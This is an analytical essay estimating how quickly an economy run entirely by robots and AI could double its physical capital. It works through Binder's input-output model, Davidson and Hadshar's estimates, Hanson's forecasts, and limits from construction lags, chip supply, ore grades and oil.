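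General-purpose robots may be a small part of what has to be copied. The starting equipment that Metzger and colleagues propose weighs about 7.7 tonnes, of which three humanoids make up 450 kilograms, or about 6 per cent. NASA's 100-tonne seed includes 4 tonnes of mobile assembly and repair robots. The proportions would differ on Earth, but equipment such as furnaces, chemical plants and power systems would still make up much of the weight. The number of robots can therefore rise quickly while the system as a whole grows slowly.

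### Whether robot hardware is good enough

Binder argues that robots have lacked a competent controller more than good hardware, and cites industrial arms as well as remote manipulators as evidence. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but they could not see or think, so engineers had to program every movement in advance at great cost.

He answers doubts about dexterity with the example of split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers worked by a cable and no sense of touch. People farm and weld with them, which is good evidence that much useful work does not need a human hand. It is weaker evidence that the work can be done without touch, because the wearer can usually feel the pull of the cable and often has one natural hand. Pushing a flexible cable into a hidden connector is much harder by sight alone, though a factory that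 designed its products for robots could avoid many such tasks.

Remote manipulators also show only that a machine can do a job, and are little evidence of what it costs. Binder himself notes that they were worth using only where a person could not be present. Slowness need not rule robots out, since a robot that takes three times as long as a person but works around the clock does as much in a day as a person does in an eight-hour shift.

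Reliability is a harder test. A robot that succeeds at each step 99 per cent of the time will complete a 100-step assembly job without an error only 37 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent per step, it succeeds about 90 per cent of the time. NASA's seed has to make a million parts a year, so even one failure in a thousand means nearly three bad parts a day. People in today's factories notice such faults and clear them. An automated factory needs machines that can do the same, and that can also fix the repair machines when they fail.

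Robots also wear out, which slows growth. A stock of machines that would grow at a continuous rate of 0.7 a year if nothing wore out would double in about a year. If a fifth of the stock wears out each year, the rate falls to 0.5 and the doubling time rises to 1.4 years. If half wears out each year, the doubling time is about 3.5 years. Short-lived robots slow growth much less if they make up only a small part of the stock. If robots are 6 per cent of it and half of them need replacing each year, the rate falls only from 0.7 to 0.67. The lifetimes of furnaces, machine tools and power stations matter more, and these are generally long.

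Binder's argument therefore holds up well for strength, precision and the basic ability to do skilled work. It is less convincing for delicate work by touch and for long periods without human help. Better control would solve part of that problem, but the rest would probably require better sensors and sturdier parts. In 2020, Borgue and Hein also thought that AI was too immature to run a large self-replicating system. They stressed this obstacle most, and it has changed faster than the others since then.

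### Where robots stand in 2026

The number of robots in the world is growing far more slowly than an industrial explosion would require. According to Davidson and Hadshar, it most recently took six years to double, growing about 12 per cent a year. This rate is a baseline for judging any acceleration, but it is a poor guide to how fast robots could copy themselves, because people still build and program them and firms buy only as many as they can use.

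Humanoids start from a much smaller number. The available figures mix past production, current prices and company ambitions, which the table separates.

| Measure | Figure | What it represents |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids ever produced, as of May 2025 | Fewer than 100,000 | Estimate of past production |
| Cost of producing a humanoid commercially, 2025 | About $30,000 to $150,000 | Estimated range |
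| Unitree G1, August 2026 | About $13,500 | Selling price of a child-sized robot |
| Tesla Optimus, August 2026 | $20,000 | Reported target for a full-sized robot |

The G1's price shows that a company can sell a small humanoid cheaply, but not that the robot can do a factory worker's job. The Optimus figure is only a target. Binder argues that humanoids should cost tens of thousands of dollars once companies make as many of them as cars, since the two use similar parts, such as motors, batteries and sensors. The comparison is a reasonable guide to the cost of materials and assembly, but companies don't yet make nearly that many humanoids.

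Their abilities are improving too. Binder reports that large language models can now direct robot arms and fly drones, and that robots trained on recordings of human operators can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes using ordinary cameras and simple grippers. Both tasks involve soft or flimsy objects, which older industrial robots handled badly. But a demonstration of a practised task doesn't show how often a robot succeeds with objects or in rooms that were not in its training data, or how long it can work without help, and factory operators need to know both. Mistakes in a factory can also do more damage than dropping a towel, since a badly seated bearing can wreck a machine.

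Some robots already make robots. Walsh describes a plant near Mount Fuji where the Japanese manufacturer Fanuc has used robots to assemble other robots since 2001. It runs around the clock without lights, heating or human supervision. This is the closest existing example of the loop that Davidson and Hadshar describe, but it automates only assembly. Other firms, which employ people, have to mine the metal and make the chips.

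Maintenance is another reason such plants still need people. Walsh himself describes robots as prone to breaking and expensive to maintain. AI can already help by predicting failures. For example, it can detect from traces of metal in a machine's oil that a bearing is wearing out. The factory can then order a new bearing and plan the stoppage, but a technician usually still has to open the machine and fit the new part.

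## How fast a fully automated economy could double with today's methods

Suppose robots could do the repair technician's job and every other job in mines, factories and power stations, using equipment no better than today's. Nobody can observe how fast such an economy would grow, so the estimates are based on what existing machines cost and produce. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the number of robots and other actuators would double in roughly one to two years. Binder uses a much more detailed method and estimates that the whole economy would double in about one year. Both estimates assume that all output goes into building more capital.

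### What factories produce compared with what they cost

Davidson and Hadshar compare the value of a factory with the value it adds in a year, meaning its sales minus the materials and services it buys. If a factory worth $1 billion adds $1 billion of new physical capital a year, the capital stock could double in a year. If it adds half a billion, doubling takes two years. For US manufacturing in 2022, they use $5.4 trillion for capital and $2.6 trillion for annual value added, which gives a doubling time of about 2.1 years.

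Davidson and Hadshar's note contains two errors, neither of which changes that result. First, it gives both figures in billions of dollars instead of trillions. *Gross domestic product (GDP) by industry* (2025), a data table from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, puts manufacturing value added in 2022 at $2,684.5 billion. FRED's *Current-Cost Net Stock of Fixed Assets* (2025) puts all private capital other than housing at about $33.7 trillion, so manufacturing's share cannot be only $5.4 billion. Second, the note's summary table inverts the ratio. Value added divided by capital is a growth rate per year, not a number of years.

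The $5.4 trillion capital figure may also be too high for estimating the doubling time. The Bureau of Economic Analysis counts intellectual property as investment alongside buildings and equipment (*Private Fixed Investment*, 2019), but robots building a second factory could reuse the first one's designs. If the figure includes designs and software, the doubling time is shorter than two years.

Davidson and Hadshar then adjust the two-year estimate. Wages are very roughly half the cost of producing physical capital, and the robots that replace workers would also cost money. They expect round-the-clock operation to outweigh the cost of the robots. They also think better direction by AI could shorten the doubling time by a factor of 2 to 4, and so they reach "roughly 1 year or less". That factor accounts for most of the reduction from two years to one, and they have no direct evidence for it.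 If better direction by AI shortened the doubling time only by the factor of 1.3 to 1.4 that studies of management suggest for better-run firms, the doubling time would be about a year and a half.

### How long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself

Their other estimate begins with a single humanoid robot. Davidson and Hadshar take the pay of an American manual worker as $40,000 a year. They multiply it by 3 because a robot could work day and night, and by 2 because AI could direct it as well as a highly productive person directs their own body. The robot's work is then worth $240,000 a year. If it costs $100,000 to make, its payback time is five months. (Their summary table inverts this ratio as well.)

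This is too short, because a robot's price includes only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it. A manufacturer might spread that cost over ten years of production. But if the number of robots doubles every year, a second factory has to be built within a year, and its full cost has to be spread over only one year's robots. Each robot's share is then ten times as high, or five times as high with a two-year doubling time.

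How much this matters depends on how much of the $100,000 pays for plant. If a quarter does and the doubling time is T years, each robot costs $75,000 + $25,000 × 10/T and earns $240,000 × T in that time. Cost and earnings are equal when T is about 1.2 years. If the entire price paid for plant, T would be about two years.

Building quickly also costs more. A new factory now takes one to two years to build, but doubling the number of robots in five months would require finishing one in weeks. Davidson and Hadshar judge that both problems ease at a doubling time of around two years, so they estimate one to two years. They then account for savings on the human planning and design work included in today's robot prices. If that work is half the cost, the doubling time halves to "about 1 year or less".

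Their estimates are inconsistent. Each method gives a doubling time of about a year or less, and their main text also suggests about a year, but the same appendix concludes that the first doublings will probably take "a few years". Most of the reasons they give just before that conclusion suggest faster doubling. For example, people would help build the early robots, and manufacturers could convert existing plants. They also note that sales of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have doubled about every two years when demand was strong. A doubling time of one to two years is a fair reading of their evidence.

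### Why payback time and doubling time differ

The whole stock of machines can double in less time than one machine takes to pay for itself. So far we have treated the two times as equal, which would be right if owners saved up the full price of a new machine before buying it. But the owner of a thousand robots can spend the robots' earnings on new ones every day, and those start work before the old ones have paid for themselves. NASA's lunar factories would also multiply faster by working together on one new factory at a time.

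If owners reinvest earnings continuously, the doubling time is 0.693 times the payback time. When a robot earns 2.4 times its cost each year, the stock of robots doubles in 0.693/2.4, or 0.29 years, which is three and a half months instead of five. For US factories, the doubling time falls from 2.1 years to 1.4 years, or to 1.7 years if 8 per cent of the capital wears out each year.

A fully automated economy would double more slowly than its robots could on their own, because the rest of the industrial network has to double too and takes far longer to earn back its cost. Binder assumes a robot that costs $30,000 and replaces labour worth $30 an hour. If it works all 8,760 hours of the year, it does about $260,000 worth of work and pays for itself in six weeks. If making robots required only other robots, their number could double in about four weeks.

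### How input-output tables give a maximum growth rate

An input-output table records what each industry buys from every other industry. An entry for aluminium smelting, for example, gives the value of the electricity and ore that smelters use. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. Binder recounts that Leontief used it in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and that his projection came within a couple of percentage points. The US Census Bureau still surveys businesses every five years for these tables, and the latest full set covers 2017. Companion tables record the equipment and buildings that each industry owns.

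Binder gives the full calculation in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the first post of a series that he published in 2026. He divides the output of an automated economy among three uses:

- Intermediate inputs are goods that production uses up, such as the electricity that melts steel.
- Depreciation is the wear on machines and buildings, which the economy has to make good every year.
- New capital is the machines and buildings that add capacity.

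People also consume goods and export them, but Binder sets both to zero to find the fastest possible growth. The balance for every industry is then

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x is a list of each industry's yearly output, and g is the growth rate. The tables A, D and B have a row and a column for each industry. For each dollar of yearly output, A gives the inputs used up, D gives the capital needed to replace what wears out, and B gives the stock of capital required. An industry growing at rate g must expand its capital at the same rate, so each year it needs new capital equal to g times that stock.

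The maximum growth rate, or von Neumann rate, is the largest g at which every industry's output still covers all three uses. It is named after John von Neumann, who also designed the self-reproducing machine. Every industry grows at this rate, and the mathematics also gives the mix of industries needed to achieve it.

### A worked example with two industries

An invented economy with two industries shows how this works. One makes machines and the other makes materials. The table lists what each industry needs to produce one unit a year.

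| Requirement | One unit of machines | One unit of materials |
|---|---|---|
| Machines used up | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Materials used up | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Machines tied up as capital | 0.8 | 1.5 |

Machines in use lose 8 per cent of their value a year. Suppose the economy makes 100 units of machines a year.

1. Those machines use up 30 units of materials, and making materials uses up some materials too. If M is the total output of materials, M = 30 + 0.2M, so M is 37.5.
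2. The machine industry uses up 10 units of machines and the materials industry uses up 1.9. That leaves 88.1 of the 100.
3. The machine industry ties up 80 units of machines as capital (0.8 × 100) and the materials industry ties up 56.25 (1.5 × 37.5). The total is 136.25.
4. Replacing 8 per cent of that stock takes 10.9 units, which leaves 77.2 for expansion.
5. The growth rate is 77.2/136.25, or about 0.57 per year, so the doubling time is 0.693/0.57, or 1.2 years.

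Any other mix would slow growth or be impossible. If the economy made 50 units of materials for every 100 of machines, 10 of those 50 units would go to waste, the capital that made them would be effectively idle, and growth would fall to 0.48. If it made only 30 units of materials, it could not build the 100 machines.

A factory's own payback time is a poor guide to how fast the whole economy can double. In the example, the machine industry looks very productive by itself because it needs only 0.8 units of capital for each unit of output. But it depends on a materials industry that needs nearly twice as much capital per unit, and that industry has to double too.

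### Binder's results for the United States

Binder solves the same problem for 398 sectors of the US economy. He counts about $27 trillion of private equipment and buildings, plus the roads, water systems and public power utilities that industry relies on, for a total of about $34 trillion. If labour were free and plants ran as they do now, the maximum growth rate would be 0.61 per year, and the economy would double in 1.1 years. Including the robots and computers that would replace workers lowers the rate to 0.56 and raises the doubling time to 1.2 years.

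Growth would be faster if plants ran longer, because the same machines would produce more. In the two-industry example, running every machine twice as many hours would halve the capital needed for each unit of output and raise growth from 0.57 to about 1.2. For real factories, Binder uses a Census Bureau survey that asks manufacturers how much they could produce. It covers full production, with no idle machines during existing shifts, and emergency utilization, with plants running around the clock at the highest output that operators say they could sustain in a national emergency. He also calculates a theoretical limit at which no plant ever stops.

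The table gives the growth rate per year for each case, with the doubling time in brackets.

| How intensively plants run | Free labour | With robots and computing | With both at ten times the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| As they do now | 0.61 (1.1 years) | 0.56 (1.2 years) | 0.33 (2.1 years) |
| Full production | 0.77 (0.90 years) | 0.72 (0.97 years) | 0.42 (1.7 years) |
| Emergency utilization | 0.85 (0.82 years) | 0.79 (0.88 years) | 0.46 (1.5 years) |
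| Every hour of the year | 1.38 (0.50 years) | 1.26 (0.55 years) | 0.69 (1.0 years) |

Binder thinks an automated economy would probably run somewhere between emergency utilization and the theoretical limit. Robots might change tools and do maintenance faster than human crews, but furnaces and motors would still have to cool and cutting tools would still wear out. The survey covers only manufacturing, so for construction he relies on average working hours, which are 40 a week. That average doesn't measure how much more a crane could lift in a week if it also ran at night, so the bottom row is much less certain than the top one.

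These rates assume an economy that already has the best mix of industries for growth, which the present economy does not have. In Binder's calculation, machinery rises from 1.1 per cent of output to 17.1 per cent, and construction from 4.7 to 19.5 per cent. Shifting production that far would take years. Construction time, the depletion of oil and ores, and any output that people consume would also reduce the rates.

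The figures describe physical output, not gross domestic product (GDP). Binder doesn't convert them to GDP because goods would become so much cheaper that today's prices would be a poor way to add them up. A doubling means twice as much steel, machinery and electricity. Living standards might not double, especially if the extra output goes into more factories.

### Why the cost of robots matters so little

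Binder assumes that a robot body costs $30,000 and, by working around the clock, replaces about four full-time workers who each cost $70,000 a year. About 10 cents' worth of robot therefore replaces a dollar of yearly wages for physical work.

The AI that controlled the robots and the AI that replaced office workers would both run in data centres. Binder uses the researcher Joe Carlsmith's central estimate that a human mind requires a thousand trillion computing operations a second. A server with eight AI chips can do about thirty times that. It costs about $275,000, or $425,000 with its share of the building, cooling and power supply. Because a server can run all 8,760 hours of the year and a person works only about 2,000, one server can replace about 130 workers. The data centre therefore costs 5 cents for each dollar of yearly wages it replaces. A server pays for itself in about two and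 a half weeks, not the one week that Binder states, but the difference hardly affects growth.

These sums are small compared with the cost of the rest of a factory. US manufacturing has about $2 of capital for every dollar of value it adds in a year. If half of that dollar now pays wages, replacing all the workers takes about 5 cents of robots and 2.5 cents of computing, which increases the factory's capital by less than 4 per cent. In Binder's full model, which also includes the effects on all the suppliers, these additions reduce growth by 8 per cent. In the fastest-growing economy, making robots accounts for only 1.4 per cent of output and data centres for 0.5 per cent, so even if robots were free, the time needed to make furnaces and buildings would still limit growth.

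Robots could also cost a good deal more without changing the estimate much. Binder considers a mass-production cost below $100,000 plausible. At $100,000, the robots would add about 18 cents to the $2.

If both robots and computing cost ten times as much, however, they would add about 75 cents. According to Binder's results, this tenfold increase would cut the growth rate by about 40 per cent and raise the doubling time at current utilization from 1.2 to 2.1 years. Binder writes in his August 2026 article that such an increase would not affect growth significantly. The economy would still grow more than ten times as fast as today's, but a delay of almost a year per doubling is significant.

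Computing is the more uncertain of the two costs. Carlsmith's plausible range for the human brain's computation spans four orders of magnitude, of which a tenfold increase covers only one. If AI workers needed a hundred times the central estimate, computing alone would take about $2.50 of capital per dollar of value added, more than the factory's buildings and machines combined. Binder replies in effect that specialised AI already does many tasks with far less computation than a brain would need, and that the cost of a given level of AI ability is falling quickly. So the conclusion that labour would be cheap is fairly safe for robot bodies, but for AI it depends on how efficiently AI workers would use computation, which nobody can yet measure.

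### Results for other industrial countries

Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, to check that the US figures were not unusual. The international tables have only 45 sectors. He set aside Ireland, where multinational companies' accounting inflates output, and the United Kingdom, where the capital data look unreliable. These countries had the two fastest results, so excluding them makes the comparison more cautious.

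The other 16 countries have an average growth rate of 0.54 per year. Germany is the slowest at 0.39 (doubling in 1.8 years) and France is the fastest at 0.68 (doubling in 1.0 years). The United States' rate is 0.54, compared with 0.61 in the more detailed tables, so finer data would probably raise the other countries' rates a little too.

This is good evidence that the result does not depend on a quirk of American accounts. But all the countries use similar machinery and employ people to operate it, so the comparison is not evidence that robots could run these industries. The list also leaves out China, the world's largest manufacturer.

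### Why Hanson expected much faster growth

The economist Robin Hanson proposed this kind of economic explosion long before, and he expected it to be much faster. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he extrapolates from two earlier jumps in the growth rate. The human population doubled about every 250,000 years when people hunted and gathered, and about every 900 years once they farmed. In the industrial era, world output has doubled about every 15 years. Growth became about 250 times faster at the first jump and 60 times faster at the second. Hanson infers that after another similar jump, the economy would double in "a week to a month".

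His own numbers give a slower result. Dividing fifteen years by 250 gives about three weeks, and dividing by 60 gives three months. The pattern is also based on only two changes, or four if one accepts his more speculative comparisons with the growth of animal brains and of the universe. He acknowledges that nobody should confidently expect such patterns to continue.

Hanson also gives three reasons why machine workers would speed up growth. Manufacturers could make them much faster than people can raise and educate children, the cost of computing has long fallen faster than the economy has grown, and computers would improve faster once more people used and studied them. Two of these reasons involve better technology, which Binder deliberately leaves out, so they are partly answering different questions.

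In the blog post *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, Hanson makes an argument closer to Binder's. He also blames slow growth on the shortage of workers, and he writes that factories can already double physical capital in a few weeks to a few months. He thinks the economy might double every month or so with machine workers. He uses an AK model, in which yearly output is A × K, where K is capital and A is how much each unit of capital produces in a year. If people reinvest all output, capital grows at the rate A minus depreciation. Binder's model works the same way, except that it has hundreds of kinds of capital instead of one.

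For the economy to double every month, each dollar of capital would have to produce more than $8 of new capital a year. US manufacturing adds about 50 cents. The gap may come partly from counting a factory's sales instead of the value it adds. A plant worth $100 million might sell $400 million of machinery a year but spend $300 million of that on parts. It would sell machinery worth as much as itself every three months, but add only $100 million of value a year, and its suppliers would have to double as well. Hanson's earlier model, from 2001, is much closer to Binder's result. In it, growth rises to roughly the rate at which computing improves, which he took to be 40 per cent a year, and the economy doubles in about two years. With present-day methods, data on real industries are a better guide than the pattern of past eras, and they don't support monthly doubling.

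### How far to trust the calculation

Binder assumes that every industry keeps using the same inputs per dollar of output as in 2017. A steel mill, for example, always needs the same ore, power and machinery for each dollar of steel, however many mills there are. He considers this cautious, because firms designed their 2017 methods around human workers and would find better ones for robots. But the assumption can also be too optimistic, because it implies that the thousandth new mill works as well as the average existing one, with an equally good site and equally reliable suppliers. Leontief's success with steel gives the assumption only limited support, because he looked five years ahead in an economy that kept roughly its existing shape, while machinery's share of Binder's economy is sixteen times as large.

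The tables are in dollars, but the growth rate doesn't depend on the price level in each sector. If the price of all materials in the two-industry example doubled, the entries in the table would change but the growth rate would stay at 0.57, because the physical quantities would be the same. Errors arise when one sector contains very different goods. A dollar of "electronics" might buy a cheap sensor or part of an advanced chip, and a robot economy might need much more of one than the other. Using 398 sectors reduces this error but doesn't eliminate it.

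The way statisticians value old machines could matter more. Binder uses figures for capital after depreciation, so a ten-year-old press counts for only part of its original price, though it may still stamp as many parts as a new one. An economy that doubles every year has to buy most of its presses new. Suppose the machines in the two-industry example had lost a third of their value but none of their output. New machines with the same capacity would then cost 1.5 times the old machines' depreciated value, growth would fall from 0.57 to 0.35, and the economy would take two years to double. The effect would probably be smaller, because many old machines do produce less, and a stock of mostly new machines needs fewer replacements. If no machines needed replacing, growth would be 0.43 and the doubling time 1.6 years.

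Extra wear from running around the clock has much less effect. Binder assumes that machines lose value at the same yearly rate however hard they work. If wear rose in proportion to output instead, he finds that growth would be about 0.025 lower at emergency utilization and about 0.09 lower at the theoretical limit. Pipelines and buildings mostly age with time rather than use. Some of the recorded depreciation comes from machines going out of date, which would not happen in an economy with no new technology.

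Binder's work has had little outside checking. He published it as a blog post, and no peer-reviewed version seems to exist. In May 2026 he revised the robot and computing figures, which lowered the growth rates moderately. He warns that the appendices, written with heavy help from AI, are less polished than the main text. Davidson and Hadshar's work does not independently confirm his, because they credit Binder and his colleague Constantin Arnscheidt with suggesting the comparison of capital with value added that gives the estimate they trust more, and Davidson commented on Binder's work before publication.

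## Delays, chips and minerals that could slow the doubling

Binder's growth rate of 0.79 per year, for an automated economy running at emergency utilization, assumes that new capital starts work as soon as it exists. But a machine has to reach its site, and the building around it may take years. This construction lag, the time between committing resources to new capital and that capital producing anything, has little effect on growth in today's economy but would greatly slow one that doubles every year.

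Suppose a builder puts steel and machinery into a factory that opens two years later. If the economy grows at 3 per cent a year, it is only about 6 per cent larger by then, so the delay matters little. If it grows at a rate of 0.8 per year, it is about five times as large. The same steel could have gone into equipment that started work at once and helped to make more equipment, so the delay effectively multiplies the factory's cost by five.

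### How a delay changes the growth rate

The simplest case is an economy with one kind of capital that never wears out and whose owners reinvest everything. A stock of K produces k × K of new capital a year, which starts work L years later. The capital that enters service today therefore comes from the smaller stock that existed L years ago. If the stock grows steadily at rate g, that earlier stock was smaller by a factor of exp(−g × L), which gives

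g = k × exp(−g × L)

The growth rate appears on both sides because faster growth makes waiting more expensive, and this in turn slows growth.

With a lag of half a year and a k of 0.8, the formula gives a growth rate of about 0.6 per year, and the doubling time rises from 10 months to 14. If k is 20, the same lag cuts growth to about 3.5 per year and raises the doubling time nearly sixfold, from 13 days to ten weeks.

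Better machines also help less in the faster economy. In an economy that doubles about once a year, doubling the productivity of machinery (k) from 0.8 to 1.6 raises growth by about 65 per cent, while halving the lag in building it adds only 14 per cent. In an economy that could double in weeks, where k is 20, building faster helps more, since doubling k raises growth by just 26 per cent and halving the lag raises it by 52 per cent.

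Binder's full model is still in the slow range. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a lag of six months for buildings and about five weeks for everything else reduces the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.66 per year. He later quotes 0.63 for the same lags, and gets 0.68 when he gives each industry its own lag. The difference hardly matters, because all three rates give a doubling time of 1.0 to 1.1 years, compared with 0.88 years without lags.

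### How long factories and power stations take to build

A six-month lag in this model corresponds to about a year of construction, because builders commit materials gradually and the average material is tied up for roughly half the construction time. Binder's benchmark for fast construction is Tesla's Shanghai car factory, which took 168 days to build. He thinks robot crews working around the clock could build most structures in three to six months.

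Many projects now take much longer. You On AI Field Guide's *Infrastructure Inertia*, which summarises work by the energy scholar Vaclav Smil, lists how long power stations and chip plants typically take. The online book *The Machine Behind AI* reports waits of 18 to 30 months for transformers, which change the voltage of electricity so that the grid can carry it.

| Project | Typical time today | What the time covers |
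|---|---|---|
| Tesla's Shanghai factory | 168 days | Construction |
| Most factories | 1 to 2 years | Construction |
| Chip plant | 4 years | Planning to operation |
| Gas power station | 3 to 5 years | Planning to operation |
| Nuclear power station | 10 years or more | Planning to operation |
| Transformer | 18 to 30 months | Order to delivery |

These times include more than physical work. Binder estimates that making a large transformer takes about three months and that the rest of the wait is time spent in a queue. He leaves queues out because, in an economy that has long grown at a steady rate, transformer plants would have grown along with their customers. He also removes all permitting time and assumes that every project goes as fast as the fastest on record. These assumptions are reasonable for estimating a maximum growth rate but optimistic for a forecast. The Tesla plant's builders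 could also order from a world economy that was not doubling within a year, an advantage that builders in a fast-growing economy would lack.

Much longer lags would still not stop the growth. The slowest combination in Binder's table has a lag of two years for structures, equivalent to four years of construction, and six months for equipment. Growth then falls to 0.46 per year, and the economy doubles every year and a half. Delays can affect individual technologies much more than the average. In a nuclear plant that takes ten years to build, materials wait five years on average, which at a growth rate of 0.6 makes the plant effectively 20 times as expensive. Power sources that can be installed quickly would therefore have a strong advantage.

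Some delays are physical, and better management cannot remove them. Concrete has to harden, the heat-resistant linings of furnaces have to cure, and chemical plants have to condition their catalysts. Binder allows two weeks for precast concrete to cure. If the economy doubles once a year, this wait raises the effective cost of the concrete by less than 3 per cent, but it would be a serious obstacle to doubling in weeks.

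A month of commissioning, the testing and adjustment after construction ends, slows the doubling more than a month of construction. All of the plant's capital is idle during commissioning, while on average only about half is tied up during construction. Binder adds a commissioning lag for 19 industries, including metals, refining, chemicals, electric power and semiconductors.

### Whether chips would hold everything else back

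A reader of Binder's first post objected that production of advanced chips might double much more slowly than that of other goods. The chip industry is very complex and has long lead times, so even enormous spending might not expand it fast enough. The reader thought a chip shortage might appear only at the fourth doubling, after the economy had used up easier ways to expand.

Advanced chip production depends on very few companies. Many chip designers outsource fabrication, usually to Taiwan's TSMC, according to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026). The most advanced plants print circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes.

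Binder, who comments as djbinder, replied that chips are too small a share of physical capital to be the bottleneck, even on pessimistic assumptions about their cost, and that the economy could make up for long lead times by building a larger chip industry. He added that he had not investigated the question in detail, and that a chip shortage might not be visible in his tables because they group chips into a broader sector. According to another comment in the discussion, production of older generations of chips would be much easier to expand than production of the newest ones because it does not need EUV machines.

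Calculating the effect of the lag supports Binder on cost. Suppose a chip plant takes four years to build and another year to reach full output, so that its capital is tied up for three years on average before it produces anything. At a growth rate of 0.65 a year, this delay makes the plant effectively seven times as expensive. If chip plants would otherwise make up 1 per cent of the economy's capital, the delay raises the total capital requirement by about 6 per cent and slows growth by roughly the same proportion.

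In the same example, though, chip plants started now would open in five years, when the industry would need 26 times today's capacity. About 25 plants would therefore have to be under construction or in commissioning for every one in operation. If robots could build a plant in a year and commission it in six months, fewer than two per operating plant would be enough. Binder's reply applies to an economy that has grown at this rate for years and already has those plants under way. Today's economy doesn't have them under way, so the reply does not answer the objection for the first few years.

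*Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* is much more pessimistic about those years. It suggests that even AGI with humanoid robots might raise the growth rate of chip manufacturing by only 20 to 30 per cent in the next two or three years, partly because ASML's machines have lead times of 12 to 18 months. Lead times alone don't rule out annual doubling. With an 18-month lead time, customers would have to order about 2.8 times as many machines as ASML was currently delivering. The harder problem is whether ASML and its specialised suppliers could expand that fast, which can't be determined from the lead time.

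The other reason is that engineers learn to avoid defects by running real wafers, the silicon discs on which a plant makes chips, and even a perfect analyst would need the data from those runs. A wafer spends about 90 days in an advanced plant. If engineers can judge a change only on finished wafers, they get about four rounds of learning a year, although they can test many changes in each round. This is a strong reason to expect slow progress on new kinds of chip. It applies less to copies of an existing plant, which could start with settings that already work, and Binder's calculation requires only copies.

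Recent shortages are a partial test of the objection. A report by IBM and the industry association SEMI found that 83 per cent of buyers of AI chips had already had supply problems. Tunguz's *The AI Cost Stack* describes a shortage that began with graphics processors in early 2023, then moved to memory and later to ordinary processors, with years between them. Relieving one shortage can therefore expose the next, as the objection predicts.

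The Machine Behind AI reports that capacity for advanced packaging, which joins processors to their memory, has been doubling every year. It forecasts that supplies of high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that AI chips use, will stay tight through 2026 and ease only by late 2027, even though all three suppliers are expanding aggressively. So human workers have doubled the capacity of at least one specialised step at the pace Binder needs, while memory has taken longer to catch up.

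The stock of AI chips has been doubling even faster, about every seven months, but this is weak evidence about how fast the whole industry can grow. Deloitte's *Semiconductor Industry Outlook* notes that AI chips are high in value but use only a small part of the industry's manufacturing capacity. Their makers can therefore expand for a while by taking capacity from other products.

Older chips would relieve some of a chip shortage, because they can run motor controllers and many sensors, which robots need in large numbers. They are a poorer substitute in data centres, where the same AI work would take more chips and more electricity.

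Chips therefore look more likely to delay the first few doublings than to set the long-run rate, unless AI workers need far more computation than a human brain does.

### How much poorer ores would slow growth

Growth also uses up the best mineral deposits. If an ore contains half as much metal, a mine has to dig and crush twice as much rock for each tonne of metal, which takes about twice the equipment. In an appendix to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder uses this rule to estimate how much more mining capital a tonne of each metal would need in a larger economy.

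| Metal | Economy 2× today's | 5× | 10× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | 1.0× | 1.2× | 1.4× |
| Aluminium | 1.0× | 1.2× | 1.4× |
| Copper | 1.4× | 2.0× | 3.3× |
| Nickel | 1.5× | 2.5× | 4.0× |
| Dysprosium | 1.7× | 4.0× | 7.0× |

Copper is probably the most important of these constraints. Almost all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the stock of buildings and machines means mining about as much again as in all of history. The average grade of mined ore has fallen from about 2 per cent copper in 1900 to 0.5 per cent. By the time the economy was ten times as large, miners would be working ore with about 0.15 per cent copper.

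That is close to a threshold of around 0.1 per cent. Below it, copper atoms sit inside ordinary rock instead of forming separate mineral grains, and extracting them might take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Long before then, manufacturers could replace much of the copper with aluminium, which is far more abundant. An aluminium cable needs about 1.6 times the cross-section to carry the same current but weighs half as much.

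Dysprosium could be a bigger problem for a robot economy. This rare-earth metal helps magnets work at high temperatures, and strong magnets make electric motors compact. To get it, miners have to extract 50 to 100 times as much of other rare earths. Motors can be made without rare earths, but they perform significantly worse.

For the first several doublings, Binder assumes that copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines need two to three times as much capital per tonne, and mines for iron and other ores about 1.5 times as much. Together, these increases reduce growth by about 0.02 per year, which lengthens the doubling time by about eight days. The effect is small because mining accounts for about 4 per cent of the supply chain for new capital. Binder has not allowed for substitution, so the real effect could be smaller. But his estimate covers only cost, and new mines, like new factories, also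 take time to open.

Another reader asked about gold and silver, which are not in Binder's table. This reader roughly calculated that extracting today's output of both metals from common rock would cost more than the entire economy produces. Gold matters because electronics makers use it for contacts and fine wires.

The calculation describes what happens after miners have exhausted the ores, and it assumes that nobody cuts back. Most newly mined gold goes into jewellery and bullion, so factories could outbid those buyers and melt down existing stocks. Binder's model includes gold and silver only as part of a group that also contains iron. If mining everything in that group took 20 times as much capital, growth would fall from 0.79 to 0.64. This suggests that precious metals could become very expensive without stopping growth, but the model does not cover a case in which electronics makers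 could not get enough gold at any price.

### When cheap oil would run out

Oil is a more serious problem because people burn most of it. The world has extracted about 1,570 billion barrels and could recover roughly 1,500 billion more. Binder estimates that a third of past production, or about 500 billion barrels, went into building the capital that now exists. Adding three times that much capital would take about 1,500 billion barrels, so he writes that quadrupling the economy would largely exhaust the supply.

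The limit probably comes sooner, because the economy would also burn oil for transport and other uses during the expansion. An appendix to the same post includes this oil, which raises the total to 700–1,000 billion barrels for each additional set. At that rate, the oil runs out when the economy is 2.5 to 3 times its present size, which could take less than two years if the economy doubles every year.

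One reader objected that companies already make liquid fuel from gas and coal on a commercial scale, and that building new capital relies less on oil than on other fuels. The second point suggests that Binder's one-third share is too high. Natural gas would also last much longer than oil, until the economy was perhaps eight to ten times today's size. Coal would last longer still, although burning that much of it would be catastrophic for the climate.

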